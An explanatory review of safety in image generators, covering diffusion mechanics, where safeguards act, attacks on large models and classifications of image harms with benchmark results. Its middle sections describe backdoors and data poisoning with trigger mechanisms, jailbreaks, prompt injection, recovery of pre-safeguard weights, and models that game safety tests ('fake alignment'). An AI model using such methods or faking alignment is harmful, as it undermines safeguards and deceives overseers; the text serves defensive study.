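# Safety of Large Generative Models: Harms from Image Generators and the Defences Against Them

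## How an image generator works and where it can be controlled

A generative model is a program that produces new text, pictures, sound or video resembling the examples in its training data. The large ones are neural networks with hundreds of millions to many billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, software repeatedly adjusts these numbers so that the network's output fits the examples better. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* that the goal is to produce data that do not occur in the training set but follow its distribution. For example, a model with a million dog photographs in its training set should be able to produce a plausible picture of a dog that nobody ever photographed.

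A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, count OpenAI's GLIDE among the earliest systems of the now common diffusion type. Stable Diffusion arrived around the same time, and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen followed. These systems can also produce a nude picture of a real person or a near copy of somebody's painting. Preventing such pictures is partly an engineering problem, because a generator is a chain of separate components, each of which can be controlled in a different way.

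### From prompt to picture

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing noise step by step. Its training runs the other way. Developers take a real picture, mix a random amount of noise into it, and have a network, the denoiser, predict the noise that they added. Training minimises the squared error

‖ε − e(x, t, c)‖²

averaged over many pictures and noise levels. Here ε is the added noise, x the noisy picture, t the step (how far the noising has gone), c the caption in numerical form, and e(x, t, c) the denoiser's prediction.

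Noising and denoising full-size images takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, reported that the strongest pixel-based models often took hundreds of GPU-days to train, and that generating 50,000 images took about five days on a single A100 processor. Their method uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks, to compress a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers (the latent) and to turn the latent back into a picture. All the noising and denoising happens on the latent.

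According to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group behind the model, the encoder divides each side of the picture by eight and keeps four numbers per position. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, holds 786,432 numbers. Its latent holds 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384, which is 48 times fewer.

Suppose someone gives this model the prompt "a red bicycle against a brick wall". The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Stable Diffusion v1 uses the unchanged text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The program then fills a latent with random numbers. A number called the seed determines these random numbers, so the same seed, prompt and settings normally produce the same picture.

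The denoiser then runs in a loop. At each step, it predicts the noise from the noisy latent, the step number and the numbers that represent the prompt. Code called the scheduler uses this prediction to compute a slightly cleaner latent, which goes back into the denoiser. Hugging Face's *Text-to-image* documentation, the manual for a widely used software package, gives 50 steps as the default. After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder converts the latent into pixels in a single pass. In the packaged version, a filter, which is a separate classifier, then checks the image for offensive or harmful content.

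The program generates a picture of a bicycle without looking up a stored photograph. What the model retains from training is spread across its weights, so nobody can delete an unwanted picture or idea as they would a file. The pictures it makes are usually new, but the CompVis card reports some memorisation, the near-exact reproduction of training images, where the training data contained duplicates.

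### Guidance

A denoiser that merely takes the prompt into account tends to follow it loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the standard remedy. At every step the program runs the denoiser twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

e = e(x, no prompt) + w [e(x, prompt) − e(x, no prompt)]

Here x is the current noisy latent, e(x, prompt) is the noise the denoiser predicts with the prompt, and e(x, no prompt) is the noise it predicts with an empty prompt. The number w sets the guidance strength. The e on the left is the combined prediction, which the scheduler uses for the next step.

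Take a single one of the 16,384 numbers in the latent. Say that the denoiser predicts 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, and that w is 7.5, the default in Hugging Face's package. Then

e = 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.95.

The prompt moved the prediction by only 0.10, and guidance turned this into a move of 0.75. With w = 0 the result would be 0.20 and the prompt would have no effect; with w = 1 it would be the plain 0.30. Above 1, as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) puts it, the process also moves actively away from the unguided prediction. (Ho and Salimans write the formula with a strength that is smaller by one, so their 6.5 is the 7.5 used here.)

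For this to work, a single network must be able to predict noise both with and without a caption. Developers train it to do both by dropping the captions from some training examples (10 per cent in the later versions of Stable Diffusion v1).

Stronger guidance makes the generated images less varied. Ho and Salimans trained a model on small images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and varied the guidance strength, w. Raising w from 1 to 5 increased the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier can label the images with confidence, from 53.7 to 260.2. Over the same range, the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far the generated set as a whole lies from real images, worsened from 1.80 to 26.22. Very light guidance, w = 1.1, gave the best distance, 1.55. They warned that the loss of diversity could do harm where some parts of the data are already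 underrepresented, a concern that applies directly to pictures of people.

The formula also matters for safety work because it lets developers push an image towards or away from a description with a few lines of code and no retraining.

### Cross-attention, where the words enter

The denoiser in Stable Diffusion v1 is a U-Net, a network that processes the latent at several scales, from coarse to fine. The prompt's numbers enter it through cross-attention layers. Each of these layers computes

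Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where Q (the queries) comes from the image features, K (the keys) and V (the values) come from the text encoder's output, and d is the length of a query. Step by step, the layer compares the query of each position in the image with the key of every token in the prompt. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The position then receives a mixture of the tokens' values in those proportions. Where the bicycle's frame is taking shape, the shares might be 0.5 for "bicycle", 0.4 for "red" and 0.1 for everything else, and the mixture of values would push that patch towards red metal.

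The layer obtains keys and values by multiplying the text encoder's output by two matrices, W_K and W_V, which are ordinary model weights. The prompt affects the image only through matrices of this kind. If a developer alters them so that a painter's name yields nearly the same keys and values as the word "artist", the name no longer produces the painter's style, and no other part of the network has to change. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes a family of edits that work this way.

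*Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) points out that methods for removing concepts generally assume that the model represents different concepts at least partly separately. Where two concepts share much of their representation, an edit aimed at one can damage the other. An edit to cross-attention changes how the word affects the picture but leaves the rest of the U-Net unchanged, including whatever it has learned about painting the targeted style.

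### Newer designs

Much of the research on safeguards was developed for the U-Net, which the leading models no longer use. Peebles and Xie replaced it with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022). The transformer handles the latent as a sequence of small patches. Esser and colleagues at Stability AI then put text tokens and image patches into one sequence and let them exchange information in both directions. They also trained the model on a straight path between picture and noise, where the mixture at a fraction t of the way is (1 − t) parts picture and t parts noise. Straight paths need fewer denoising steps. FLUX.2-klein, the base model in *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on generating chosen subjects, has 9 billion parameters and takes four steps.

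These models lack the U-Net's separate cross-attention layers. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how FLUX combines 512 text tokens and, for a 512 by 512 pixel image, 1,024 image tokens into one sequence of 1,536. A single attention table covers all pairs of tokens, and the block in which image tokens draw on text tokens serves the same function as the U-Net's cross-attention. The same layers also handle the relations between image patches and update the text tokens. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) suggests that the text tokens therefore carry information about the half-finished image.

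Zhang and colleagues conclude that edits which depend on separate cross-attention transfer poorly to the newer models. They were proposing a rival method, so they had a reason to stress the failure. But their structural argument, that an edit designed for a layer handling only the link between words and image has no exact counterpart in the newer models, does not depend on that motive. Results from Stable Diffusion v1 need retesting on diffusion transformers before anyone relies on them there.

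Image editing adds a user's reference picture to the model's inputs. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes how tokens from this picture join the text and the noise in the same sequence. The harmful part of a request can then be in the picture, where a check that reads only the prompt will miss it.

Chat models generate images in two main ways. Some write a prompt and send it to a separate image generator, which gives the language model a chance to refuse or reword the request first. Others produce the picture themselves as a series of image tokens, much as they produce words. Rombach and colleagues discussed transformers that use this second, autoregressive approach in 2021. A purely autoregressive model has no denoising loop, so safeguards that act inside that loop do not apply to it, but checks on the prompt and the finished picture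 still do. The two approaches can also be combined, and outsiders often cannot tell which design a commercial product uses.

### Where a safeguard can act

In the order in which an image comes about, there are six points of control:

- Training data: developers can take harmful or private pictures out of the collection before the model learns from them.
- Weights: developers can retrain or edit the finished model, and concept removal, which stops it from producing a chosen object, person, style or nudity, belongs here.
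- Prompt: a filter can block a request before generation starts.
- Generation steps: software can alter the denoiser's predictions or its attention while the image forms, which is called steering and leaves the weights as they are.
- Finished image: a second filter can examine the picture and withhold it.
- Publication: the operator can attach a provenance mark, meaning signed metadata or a hidden signal that records how the image was made.

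Failing to remove harmful material at an early point leaves more to do at later ones. According to the CompVis model card, Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-5B, a set of captioned pictures from the web that contains adult material. The model is, in the card's words, "not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms and considerations". For later versions, the rules listed in the card for selecting training images concern size, attractiveness and watermarks.

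### Hosted and open-weight models

Who can use these six points, and for how long, depends on where the model runs. A hosted model is one that users reach only through its operator's service. They send a prompt, perhaps with a picture, and receive an image or a refusal. All the processing happens on the operator's machines, so the operator can keep every safeguard running at once, replace a weak filter overnight and close the account of someone who keeps probing for weaknesses. Users can still search for adversarial prompts, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent. Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who can send prompts and study the results but cannot access or alter the weights, the defence or the machine.

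That assumption fails with an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and alter the parameters. Stable Diffusion v1 has 860 million parameters in its U-Net and 123 million in its text encoder, and Hugging Face notes that it runs on consumer graphics cards. In Hugging Face's package, the image filter is separate from the denoiser and the decoder, and whoever runs the software decides whether to use it. Prompt filters and steering are also code around the model, so the same person controls them too. In Calvin University's teaching notebook, *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, the guidance formula is one line of code that any student can rewrite.

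The remaining safeguards are those that developers built in before release, through the training data or the weights. They are included in the download, which is the main attraction of concept removal for open-weight models. But fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can teach a model something its developers left out or removed. Users do not have to do this training themselves, because Hugging Face's package can load small files of additional weights that other people have made and shared. If developers later find a flaw, they cannot recall the copies already in circulation.

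This distinction describes how people access a model, so the same model can fall on both sides of it. A company may run an open-weight model behind its own website with strict filters, while others run the same weights at home with none. If a defence has been shown to hold up against prompts alone, that result applies only to the website. A test for the copy at home must also let the attacker change the weights.

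## Safety problems shared by large models

What can go wrong with a model depends largely on what an attacker controls. An attacker may control only the prompt, or the weights as well. Anyone who puts text or pictures on the web may also be supplying training data for future models. This applies to both chatbots and programs that act on a user's behalf, and researchers describe it in terms borrowed from computer security.

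The 2025 edition of *Safety at Scale* (Ma, Gao and colleagues) collects 390 technical papers and sorts them by class of model and type of attack. About 60 per cent present attacks and 40 per cent present defences. Language models and diffusion models account for more than 60 per cent of the total. This share reflects what researchers have studied and does not measure where the harm is greatest.

### Six classes of model

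The survey divides large models into six classes:

- Vision models take in a picture and return a label or an outline. The Segment Anything Model, for example, marks where each object in a photograph begins and ends.
- Language models produce text, including computer code.
- Vision-language pre-training models learn to match pictures with captions. CLIP, whose text encoder Stable Diffusion v1 uses, belongs here.
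- Vision-language chat models answer questions about pictures as well as text. Developers build them by connecting an image encoder to a language model.
- Diffusion models generate pictures or video from noise.
- Agents are language or vision-language models with access to tools such as a browser or an email account, so that they can act as well as answer.

Different classes of large models share components. Many chat models process pictures with CLIP's image encoder, and several image generators process prompts with its text encoder. A weakness in CLIP can therefore affect products that seem unrelated.

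### Inputs that cause errors or waste computing time

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the model produce a mistake. The attacker controls only the input, and the mistake harms people who rely on the output. A model converts pixels or letters into numbers, and a small, carefully chosen change to the input can cause a large enough change in those numbers to produce a wrong label or a false description. In one line of research that Ma and colleagues review, altered images made chat models write captions that could direct readers to harmful websites.

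Attackers can sometimes mislead a model without seeing its weights. In the 2023 Attack Bard test, researchers used models they could inspect to create misleading images, then showed the images to Google's Bard, a hosted chatbot. The images also misled Bard, despite its defences.

An attacker can alter an image generator's prompt so that the picture comes out distorted or without its subject. When researchers replaced letters in prompts with lookalikes from Korean or Arabic script, the images shifted towards cultural stereotypes. A user who typed such a letter by accident would get the same result, because the model would receive the same text.

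An energy-latency attack is meant to waste computing time. A language model generates tokens one at a time until it produces one that ends the answer, and certain inputs delay that final token. If an answer runs to 2,000 tokens where 200 would do, the operator pays for ten times as many runs of the model and other users wait longer. Researchers did this to four vision-language models using specially made pictures. Another attack, SlowFormer, increased the amount of computation vision models used while preserving their accuracy, so testing accuracy alone would not reveal it. Diffusion models are less exposed to this kind of attack because the operator normally fixes the number of denoising steps before generation starts.

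### Poisoned training data and backdoors

Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in a training set. The attacker does not need access to the finished model, only a way to add examples to the data, such as through a website that the developer's software will copy. Some poisoning makes a model worse overall. Poisoning can also create a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a particular trigger appears in the input and then makes it do what the attacker chose. Ordinary testing is unlikely to uncover a backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger.

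Training on more clean text may not protect a model from a small number of poisoned documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, training the larger models on proportionally more clean text. The training text also included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to plant a backdoor that would make the model's output useless when a trigger appeared. The backdoor worked reliably at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100.

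For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens, or about one token in 625,000. For the smallest model, the share was about 22 times higher, at 0.0035 per cent, but the result was the same. Developers therefore need to limit the number of suspect documents, not just their percentage of the training data. The experiment covered text, a simple kind of backdoor and models that are small by current standards, so it does not establish how many pictures an attacker would need to poison an image generator.

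Fine-tuning, which needs less data than the original training, can also be poisoned. Shadowcast, a 2024 attack on vision-language chat models, needed only 50 normal-looking poisoned samples to make models misidentify objects or describe pictures misleadingly.

A backdoor in an image generator makes it produce a preset picture, object or style when a trigger is present. Attackers can train a backdoored model themselves and publish it, typically with a visual trigger that they add to the starting noise. They can also poison somebody else's training data and put the trigger in the prompt. Ma and colleagues list attacks that added a patch of pixels, replaced one object with another, or changed the style of the whole picture. BAGM, an attack from 2023, linked general words such as "drinks" to a particular brand, so users would receive advertising that they had not requested and might not recognise.

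Another backdoor sits entirely in the text encoder, so someone who inspected only the denoiser would find nothing wrong. When a special character appears in the prompt, the encoder encodes a different meaning, and the denoiser generates an image to match. Attackers have also planted triggers through the small-scale fine-tuning that people use to teach a generator a new face or object. This is a particular concern for open-weight models, because their users routinely download additional weights from strangers.

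Defenders look for traces that a trigger leaves. T2IShield examines the cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each word influences each part of the picture. A trigger tends to suppress the influence of all the other words. T2IShield depends on separate cross-attention layers, so it would need adapting for newer models such as FLUX. Ufid makes small changes to the input, which alter a normal picture but hardly affect a backdoored one. Other methods try to reconstruct the trigger and then remove the model's response to it.

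### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, a user writes an adversarial prompt to try to get output that the model's safeguards are meant to block. This usually harms someone other than the user, such as the subject of a sexual image or the target of a scam.

Ma and colleagues argue that jailbreaks are harder to defend against than adversarial inputs. An altered photograph must still look normal to people, which limits how much the attacker can change it. A jailbreak can use any text, so a defence that recognises one set of wordings may fail on the next. The argument is sound, but it leaves out that a hosted model's operator can block persistent attackers.

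Jailbreaks also carry over from one class of model to another. JailBreakV-28K, a 2024 collection of 28,000 test cases, measured how well jailbreaks for text-only models worked on chat models that accept pictures. Success rates were high across ten open models.

Larger models are not necessarily safer. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for safety, security and privacy, compares four sizes of Google's Gemma-3 language model. The share of answers judged harmful was 6.2 per cent for the model with 1 billion parameters, 8.6 per cent for 4 billion, 15.6 per cent for 12 billion and 14.5 per cent for 27 billion. These figures cover the whole test set, not jailbreaks alone. They also come from one model family, and a small model may do better partly because it is less able to write a useful harmful answer.

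Safeguards for image generators can be built into the weights or placed around them, and how people attack them depends on how much of the system they can access. Someone who sees only the output of a hosted service mostly tries to get past its filters. Someone who also has the text encoder, or the whole model, can look for ways to bring back content that developers trained or edited out. Researchers have found jailbreaks at each of these levels of access. Ma and colleagues classify concept removal as a defence against jailbreaks, but it also has to handle ordinary requests, such as a prompt that names a painter, from users who aren't trying to get around a safeguard.

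In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, email or document that the model reads while working for a user, who is often the victim. Language models receive instructions and source material as one sequence of tokens, and they have no fully reliable way to tell the user's instructions from text in a document. In InjecAgent, a 2024 study, a command inside a product review was enough to trigger actions the user had not requested. AgentDojo, a benchmark from the same year, tests resistance to hidden instructions with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases.

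### Extraction of data and models

Extraction attacks take information out of a model. The most limited kind, membership inference, aims only to determine whether a particular picture or text was in the training data. For a diffusion model, one method is to add noise to the picture and measure the denoiser's squared error in predicting that noise. Training minimises this same error, so an unusually small value suggests that the picture was in the training data. Such an attack could expose a patient whose scan was in a medical training set. It could also help a photographer find out whether a company had used her work.

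Data extraction recovers training data that a model has memorised. Ma and colleagues report that both language models and diffusion models memorise small portions of their training data. Extraction harms people whose private details or work the model reproduces.

Model extraction copies a model, which usually harms its developer. A fully open-weight model has little left to steal, but one extraction attack is relevant to safety. Spectral DeTuning recovered the original weights of Stable Diffusion and of the language model Mistral-7B from several fine-tuned versions of each. If a company keeps its original model private but releases enough fine-tuned versions with added safeguards, in the form this attack requires, outsiders may be able to recover the original model, which lacks those safeguards.

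### Threats specific to agents

An agent inherits the weaknesses of the models inside it and adds its own, because it reads material from strangers, keeps a memory between tasks and can carry out a bad decision before anyone reviews it. AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, planted harmful examples in an agent's memory or reference material, which the agent retrieved when a trigger appeared. This did not require retraining the model. In AgentSmith, also from 2024, a single altered image jailbroke one vision-language agent and then spread to others as the agents interacted.

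Ma and colleagues argue that agents become more vulnerable as they become more capable. This is plausible because each new tool gives outsiders another way to reach the agent and gives the agent another way to do damage. But better models may also resist some attacks more reliably, so a more capable agent is not always less safe, and only tests on the complete system can show which effect is larger.

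### Which threats reach image generators

The table pairs each attack type with each of the six classes. A dash means the 2025 survey has no separate entry for that pair, but the class may still be vulnerable to the attack.

| Threat | Vision | Language | Pre-training | Chat | Agents | Diffusion models, and the form the threat takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Altered prompts that spoil the picture or change its subject |
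| Poisoning and backdoors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Triggers in the prompt or starting noise that call up a preset picture |
| Jailbreaks | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Prompts that get past filters or bring back removed concepts |
| Prompt injection | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Energy-latency attacks | Under adversarial inputs | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Membership inference | – | – | – | – | – | Tests of whether a picture was in the training data |
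| Data extraction | – | Yes | – | – | – | Near copies of training pictures |
| Model extraction | – | Yes | – | – | – | Recovery of weights from before fine-tuning |
| Attacks on tools, memory or other agents | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |

The dash for prompt injection applies to a standalone image generator, which takes its prompt from one user, so a third party has nowhere to hide an instruction. But many people now use image generators through a chat model that reads documents and writes the prompt for them. An instruction hidden in one of those documents could change the image, although the attack is strictly on the chat model.

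### Risks without an attacker

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) starts from the harm, whereas nearly everything in this scheme starts with someone attacking a model. Governments commissioned the report after the 2023 AI Safety Summit. It covers general-purpose AI, including image generators such as Midjourney and DALL-E 3, and groups the risks under three headings.

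Malicious use covers scams, blackmail, non-consensual intimate images, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions include false information, faulty code and loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI and include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions.

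Image generators differ most from agents in how they malfunction. Bengio and colleagues consider the risks higher with agents, because agents act autonomously and people have less chance to intervene before a failure causes harm. An image generator on its own only returns a picture, and a person or another program must take any further step.

The two schemes also treat image harms differently. Suppose a man downloads an open-weight model and makes a nude picture of a colleague. If the model had no filter, he did not need to attack it. *Safety at Scale* has no obvious place for this case, because a jailbreak requires a safeguard to bypass. Bengio and colleagues classify it as malicious use. They consider such harms well documented, but add that systematic data on their frequency and severity remain limited.

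Ma and colleagues cover near copies of a photographer's picture under data extraction, and discuss the protection of intellectual property at length. But Bengio and colleagues restricted the 2026 edition of their report to risks at the frontier of AI capability, leaving out privacy, copyright, bias and environmental effects, all of which the 2025 edition had covered.

Neither scheme has a main heading for demographic stereotypes. Ma and colleagues mention them mostly when discussing particular attacks and when discussing tools that reduce bias. Only the international report covers effects on employment. Its evidence, from before December 2025, showed no overall effect but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. A developer who used only the security scheme could therefore fix every vulnerability it lists and still release a generator that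 stereotypes people or harms them when it works as intended.

### Causes that the models share

Several of these problems have common origins, though the evidence for them varies in strength.

One shared problem is that the training data is too large for people to inspect. Looking at five billion pictures, roughly the size of LAION-5B, would take nearly 160 years at one picture per second without a break. Developers have to rely on software to check the data, and some harmful material will get through. Researchers have found likely backdoor samples in Conceptual Captions 3M, a much smaller set of captioned pictures. Ma and colleagues describe these samples as potentially unintentional and report that they had ended up in publicly available CLIP encoders. Together with the experiment on 250 documents, this is good evidence that a small amount of bad data can affect a large model, but it does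 not show what proportion of real-world harm comes from such data.

Another cause is that capabilities combine in ways that nobody planned. Models are known to combine concepts they have learned, and image generators are built to do so. A model that has learned about astronauts and horses can draw an astronaut on a horse even if its training data contained no such picture. The same ability undermines safeguards. Ma and colleagues note that a removed concept may return when a prompt uses a synonym or describes its parts. In chat models, the ability to read text in images let jailbreaks bypass safeguards that developers had built for typed text.

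It is less certain how well developers could predict such combinations. Bengio and colleagues say that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that how models work internally remains poorly understood. Ma and colleagues treat how a weakness spreads between pictures and text as an open research question. They also suggest that diffusion models produce harmful pictures partly because the models do not fully understand prompts. This is an argument rather than a finding, and it explains only some cases. When a prompt plainly asks for a nude picture of a named person, a model that understood language better would follow the prompt more accurately.

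The remaining cause is that safety training seems to change a model's behaviour more than its knowledge. Ma and colleagues cite research on "fake alignment", in which a model scores well on safety tests without learning the principle behind them. They also cite work suggesting that safety training can mainly affect the first few tokens of an answer. Results from the larger Gemma-3 models in *SSP-Bench* fit this account. Researchers who read the models' answers found an ethical warning at the start, followed by the harmful content in full. This pattern is suggestive, but it does not show what happened inside the model.

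An adversarial prompt can defeat a safeguard without changing the model's weights, so the model must already have been able to produce the forbidden content. Why it still can is unsettled. An image generator may have kept the removed concept and lost only its link to the usual word, or it may have lost the concept and rebuilt something similar from others it still had, such as skin, bodies and poses. Both would produce the same picture, but they call for different remedies. The first requires a deeper edit to the concept itself, while the second might require removing things that users legitimately want.

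## How the harms of image generators are classified

A generated picture of a passport in a stranger's name can be classified in several ways. *T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a set of safety tests for image generators, treats identity documents as a privacy problem. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for models that both read and generate images, treats a fake passport as forgery. A classification by cause would list the picture as misuse, and a classification by victim would list it under harm to the stranger and to the bank that accepted the document.

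Classifications of image harms differ mainly because some group harms by what the picture shows, others by whom it harms, and others by how the harm comes about. Building a filter requires a description of what the picture shows, but a developer choosing between a filter and better training data also needs to know what causes the harm.

### Sorting by victim or by cause

*Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh, 2023) reviews the literature and identifies 22 types of risk, from biased data to malicious use. It arranges them by six groups of stakeholders. Developers, users, regulators and affected parties (people whom the output influences) come from earlier work. The paper adds data sources, who created the training images, and data subjects, who appear in them.

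One person can belong to several groups. A photographer whose pictures went into the training data is a data source, and if clients then stop hiring her, she is also an affected party. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, lists loss of work for creatives among the risks in the typology. No image filter could detect that harm, because it can occur even when nothing is wrong with any of the pictures.

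Bird and colleagues also separate representational harms, which concern how pictures portray a group, from allocative harms, which concern who gets jobs, money or services. They call a risk "observed" if researchers have studied it empirically and "anticipated" if experts have mainly predicted it. A risk that was only anticipated in 2023 may be well documented now.

*Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide for industry and public authorities, sorts risks by cause instead. It lists nine risks from proper use, seven from misuse and twelve from attacks on the model. The same picture could fall under any of these headings. A model might produce a nude in response to an innocent prompt, because a user asked for one, or because the model contains a backdoor. Better training data might prevent the first case and a prompt filter might prevent the second, but neither would be certain to stop the third.

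### Sorting by what the picture shows

Most tests of image generators sort by content, because a person or a classifier can then label each picture. T2ISafety has three domains, 12 tasks and 44 categories, which Li and colleagues based on regulations and on the rules of companies such as OpenAI and Midjourney:

- Fairness covers gender, age and race.
- Toxicity covers sexual content, hate, humiliation, violence, illegal activity and disturbing content.
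- Privacy covers public figures, identity documents and intellectual property.

The 11 fairness categories are groups of people, such as "female" or "elderly", and not kinds of harm. A single picture of a male surgeon is not unfair. Unfairness shows up only when a model draws many surgeons and nearly all of them are men, so Li and colleagues measured it over sets of pictures:

D = 1 − H(P) / log n

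Here n is the number of groups, P is each group's share of the pictures, and H(P) is the entropy of those shares, which is highest when they are equal. D is 0 for an even split and 1 if every picture shows the same group. If 90 of 100 people in a model's pictures are men and 10 are women, D is about 0.53. Using equal shares as the ideal is a choice, and someone who thought pictures should match a country's population would need a different formula.

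For toxicity and privacy, Li and colleagues measured the share of pictures judged safe; the remainder is the unsafe rate. They used 2,669 prompts in all. ImageGuard, a classifier they had trained on pictures labelled by people, judged the results.

Across 15 models, the unsafe rate for toxicity ranged from 17.4 per cent (Stable Diffusion XL) to 63.7 per cent (Vila-u), and the rate for privacy ranged from 25.8 per cent (Show-o) to 66 per cent (the medium version of Stable Diffusion 3). Newer models were not reliably safer, as Stable Diffusion 3 did worse than the older XL model in both domains. Li and colleagues also tested four methods for suppressing unwanted concepts in Stable Diffusion v1.5. The best, MACE, cut the unsafe rate for toxicity from 47.3 to 20.1 per cent.

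Every model scored worse on race than on gender, but this finding depends on ImageGuard's judgements about race, which are its least reliable. Li and colleagues compared its labels with people's using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.84 for gender and only 0.32 for race.

The results for individual tasks need even more caution. Li and colleagues report that 54.3 per cent of Stable Diffusion v1.5's pictures were safe on the hate task in one table and 96.9 per cent in another, and they do not explain the difference. They also acknowledge that they barely covered misinformation, including deepfakes, so a model could do well on T2ISafety and still be very good at faking news photographs.

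### What the open datasets cover

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) derives its risk categories from existing rules. According to *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a set of tests built on these categories, the sources were eight government frameworks from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine companies. The scheme groups 314 specific risks from these documents into 45 categories, then into 16 broader ones, and finally into four: system and operational risks, content safety, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks.

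In *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI*, Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used the scheme to find out what researchers test. They collected eight public datasets containing 119,561 prompts and had the language model GPT-4o mini assign each prompt to one of the 16 groups or to one of two they added, "benign" and "harmful – other".

About 49 per cent of the prompts concerned sexual content, and no other kind of harm exceeded 7.72 per cent. Few prompts covered discrimination, misinformation, crime (including child nudity and trafficking) or health. Fraud, terrorism and eating disorders were severely underrepresented. The manipulation group contained 91 prompts. Only 1.6 per cent of all prompts were in languages other than English.

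Much of this imbalance comes from one dataset, SafeGenExplicit56k, which supplied 55,993 captions for sexually explicit images, or 47 per cent of all prompts. Several of the smaller datasets are much better balanced, so researchers can reduce the imbalance by choosing carefully.

The count for discrimination is also low partly because Bavalatti and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful only if a person could readily see the harm in its wording. Prompts that look innocent but test for stereotypes therefore went into the benign group, which held about a quarter of the collection.

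The reviewers checked 1,316 labels by hand and found that 96 per cent of those for sexual content were correct, compared with 56 per cent for deception and 39 per cent for fundamental rights. These figures measure precision, the share of labelled prompts that belong under the label. They do not show how many deceptive prompts the model missed, so the true number of deceptive prompts could be higher or lower than the count. The gap between sexual content and manipulation is wide enough that it would remain even with many labelling errors, but the ranking of the rare harms might change.

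### Models that both read and draw

All of these datasets consist of written prompts. When a system also accepts pictures, a harmless picture and a harmless instruction can together produce something harmful. UniSAFE has 6,802 test cases across seven tasks, four that output a picture and three that output text. It classifies pictures into seven categories: violence, sexual content, hate, illicit and dangerous content, forgery and manipulation, legal rights, and disturbing content.

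Lee and colleagues wrote 781 descriptions of harmful pictures and turned each into a test for all four image tasks. Because the intended result is the same across tasks, a difference in the unsafe rate should reflect how the request reached the model. Three AI models judged the outputs, and on a sample their average ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with people's ratings. The table gives unsafe rates in per cent for two commercial systems from 2025 and one open model.

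| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | OmniGen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture from a prompt | 26.4 | 44.0 | 55.8 |
| Edit of one picture | 29.0 | 51.6 | 44.9 |
| Combination of two pictures | 34.8 | 43.5 | 26.1 |
| Picture edited over several turns | 31.3 | 53.9 | 17.4 |
| Text from a prompt | 6.2 | 36.4 | 44.3 |
| Text from a picture | 5.5 | 26.5 | 32.8 |
| Text from a picture and a prompt | 12.7 | 36.0 | 34.6 |

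GPT-5 produced harmful pictures far more often than harmful text. All of its refusals to make pictures came from the system around the model rather than the model itself, as did Gemini's. Lee and colleagues suggest that extra filters may explain this.

They also conclude that commercial systems are riskier when combining pictures or editing over several turns than when given a plain prompt. The figures for GPT-5 support this, but Gemini did no worse when combining pictures than with a plain prompt. OmniGen2 shows the opposite pattern, but its low rates for the harder tasks may partly reflect inability rather than caution, as may those of the smallest Gemma-3 model.

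### A working table of harms

The table below has separate columns for content, victim and cause. "Usually" in the last column means that someone normally intends the harm, but it can also happen by accident.

| Class of harm | Example | Main victims | Visible in the image itself? | Needs a malicious user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-consensual intimate images | A nude made from a colleague's holiday photograph | The person shown | The nudity is, the lack of consent is not | Usually |
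| CSAM | A sexual picture of a child, photographed or generated | Children | Usually, though age can be unclear | Usually |
| Unwanted sexual, violent or disturbing content | A bloody scene from a harmless prompt | Users and viewers | Yes | No |
| Hate and harassment | A picture mocking a religious minority | The group or person targeted | Often, but some symbols need context | Usually |
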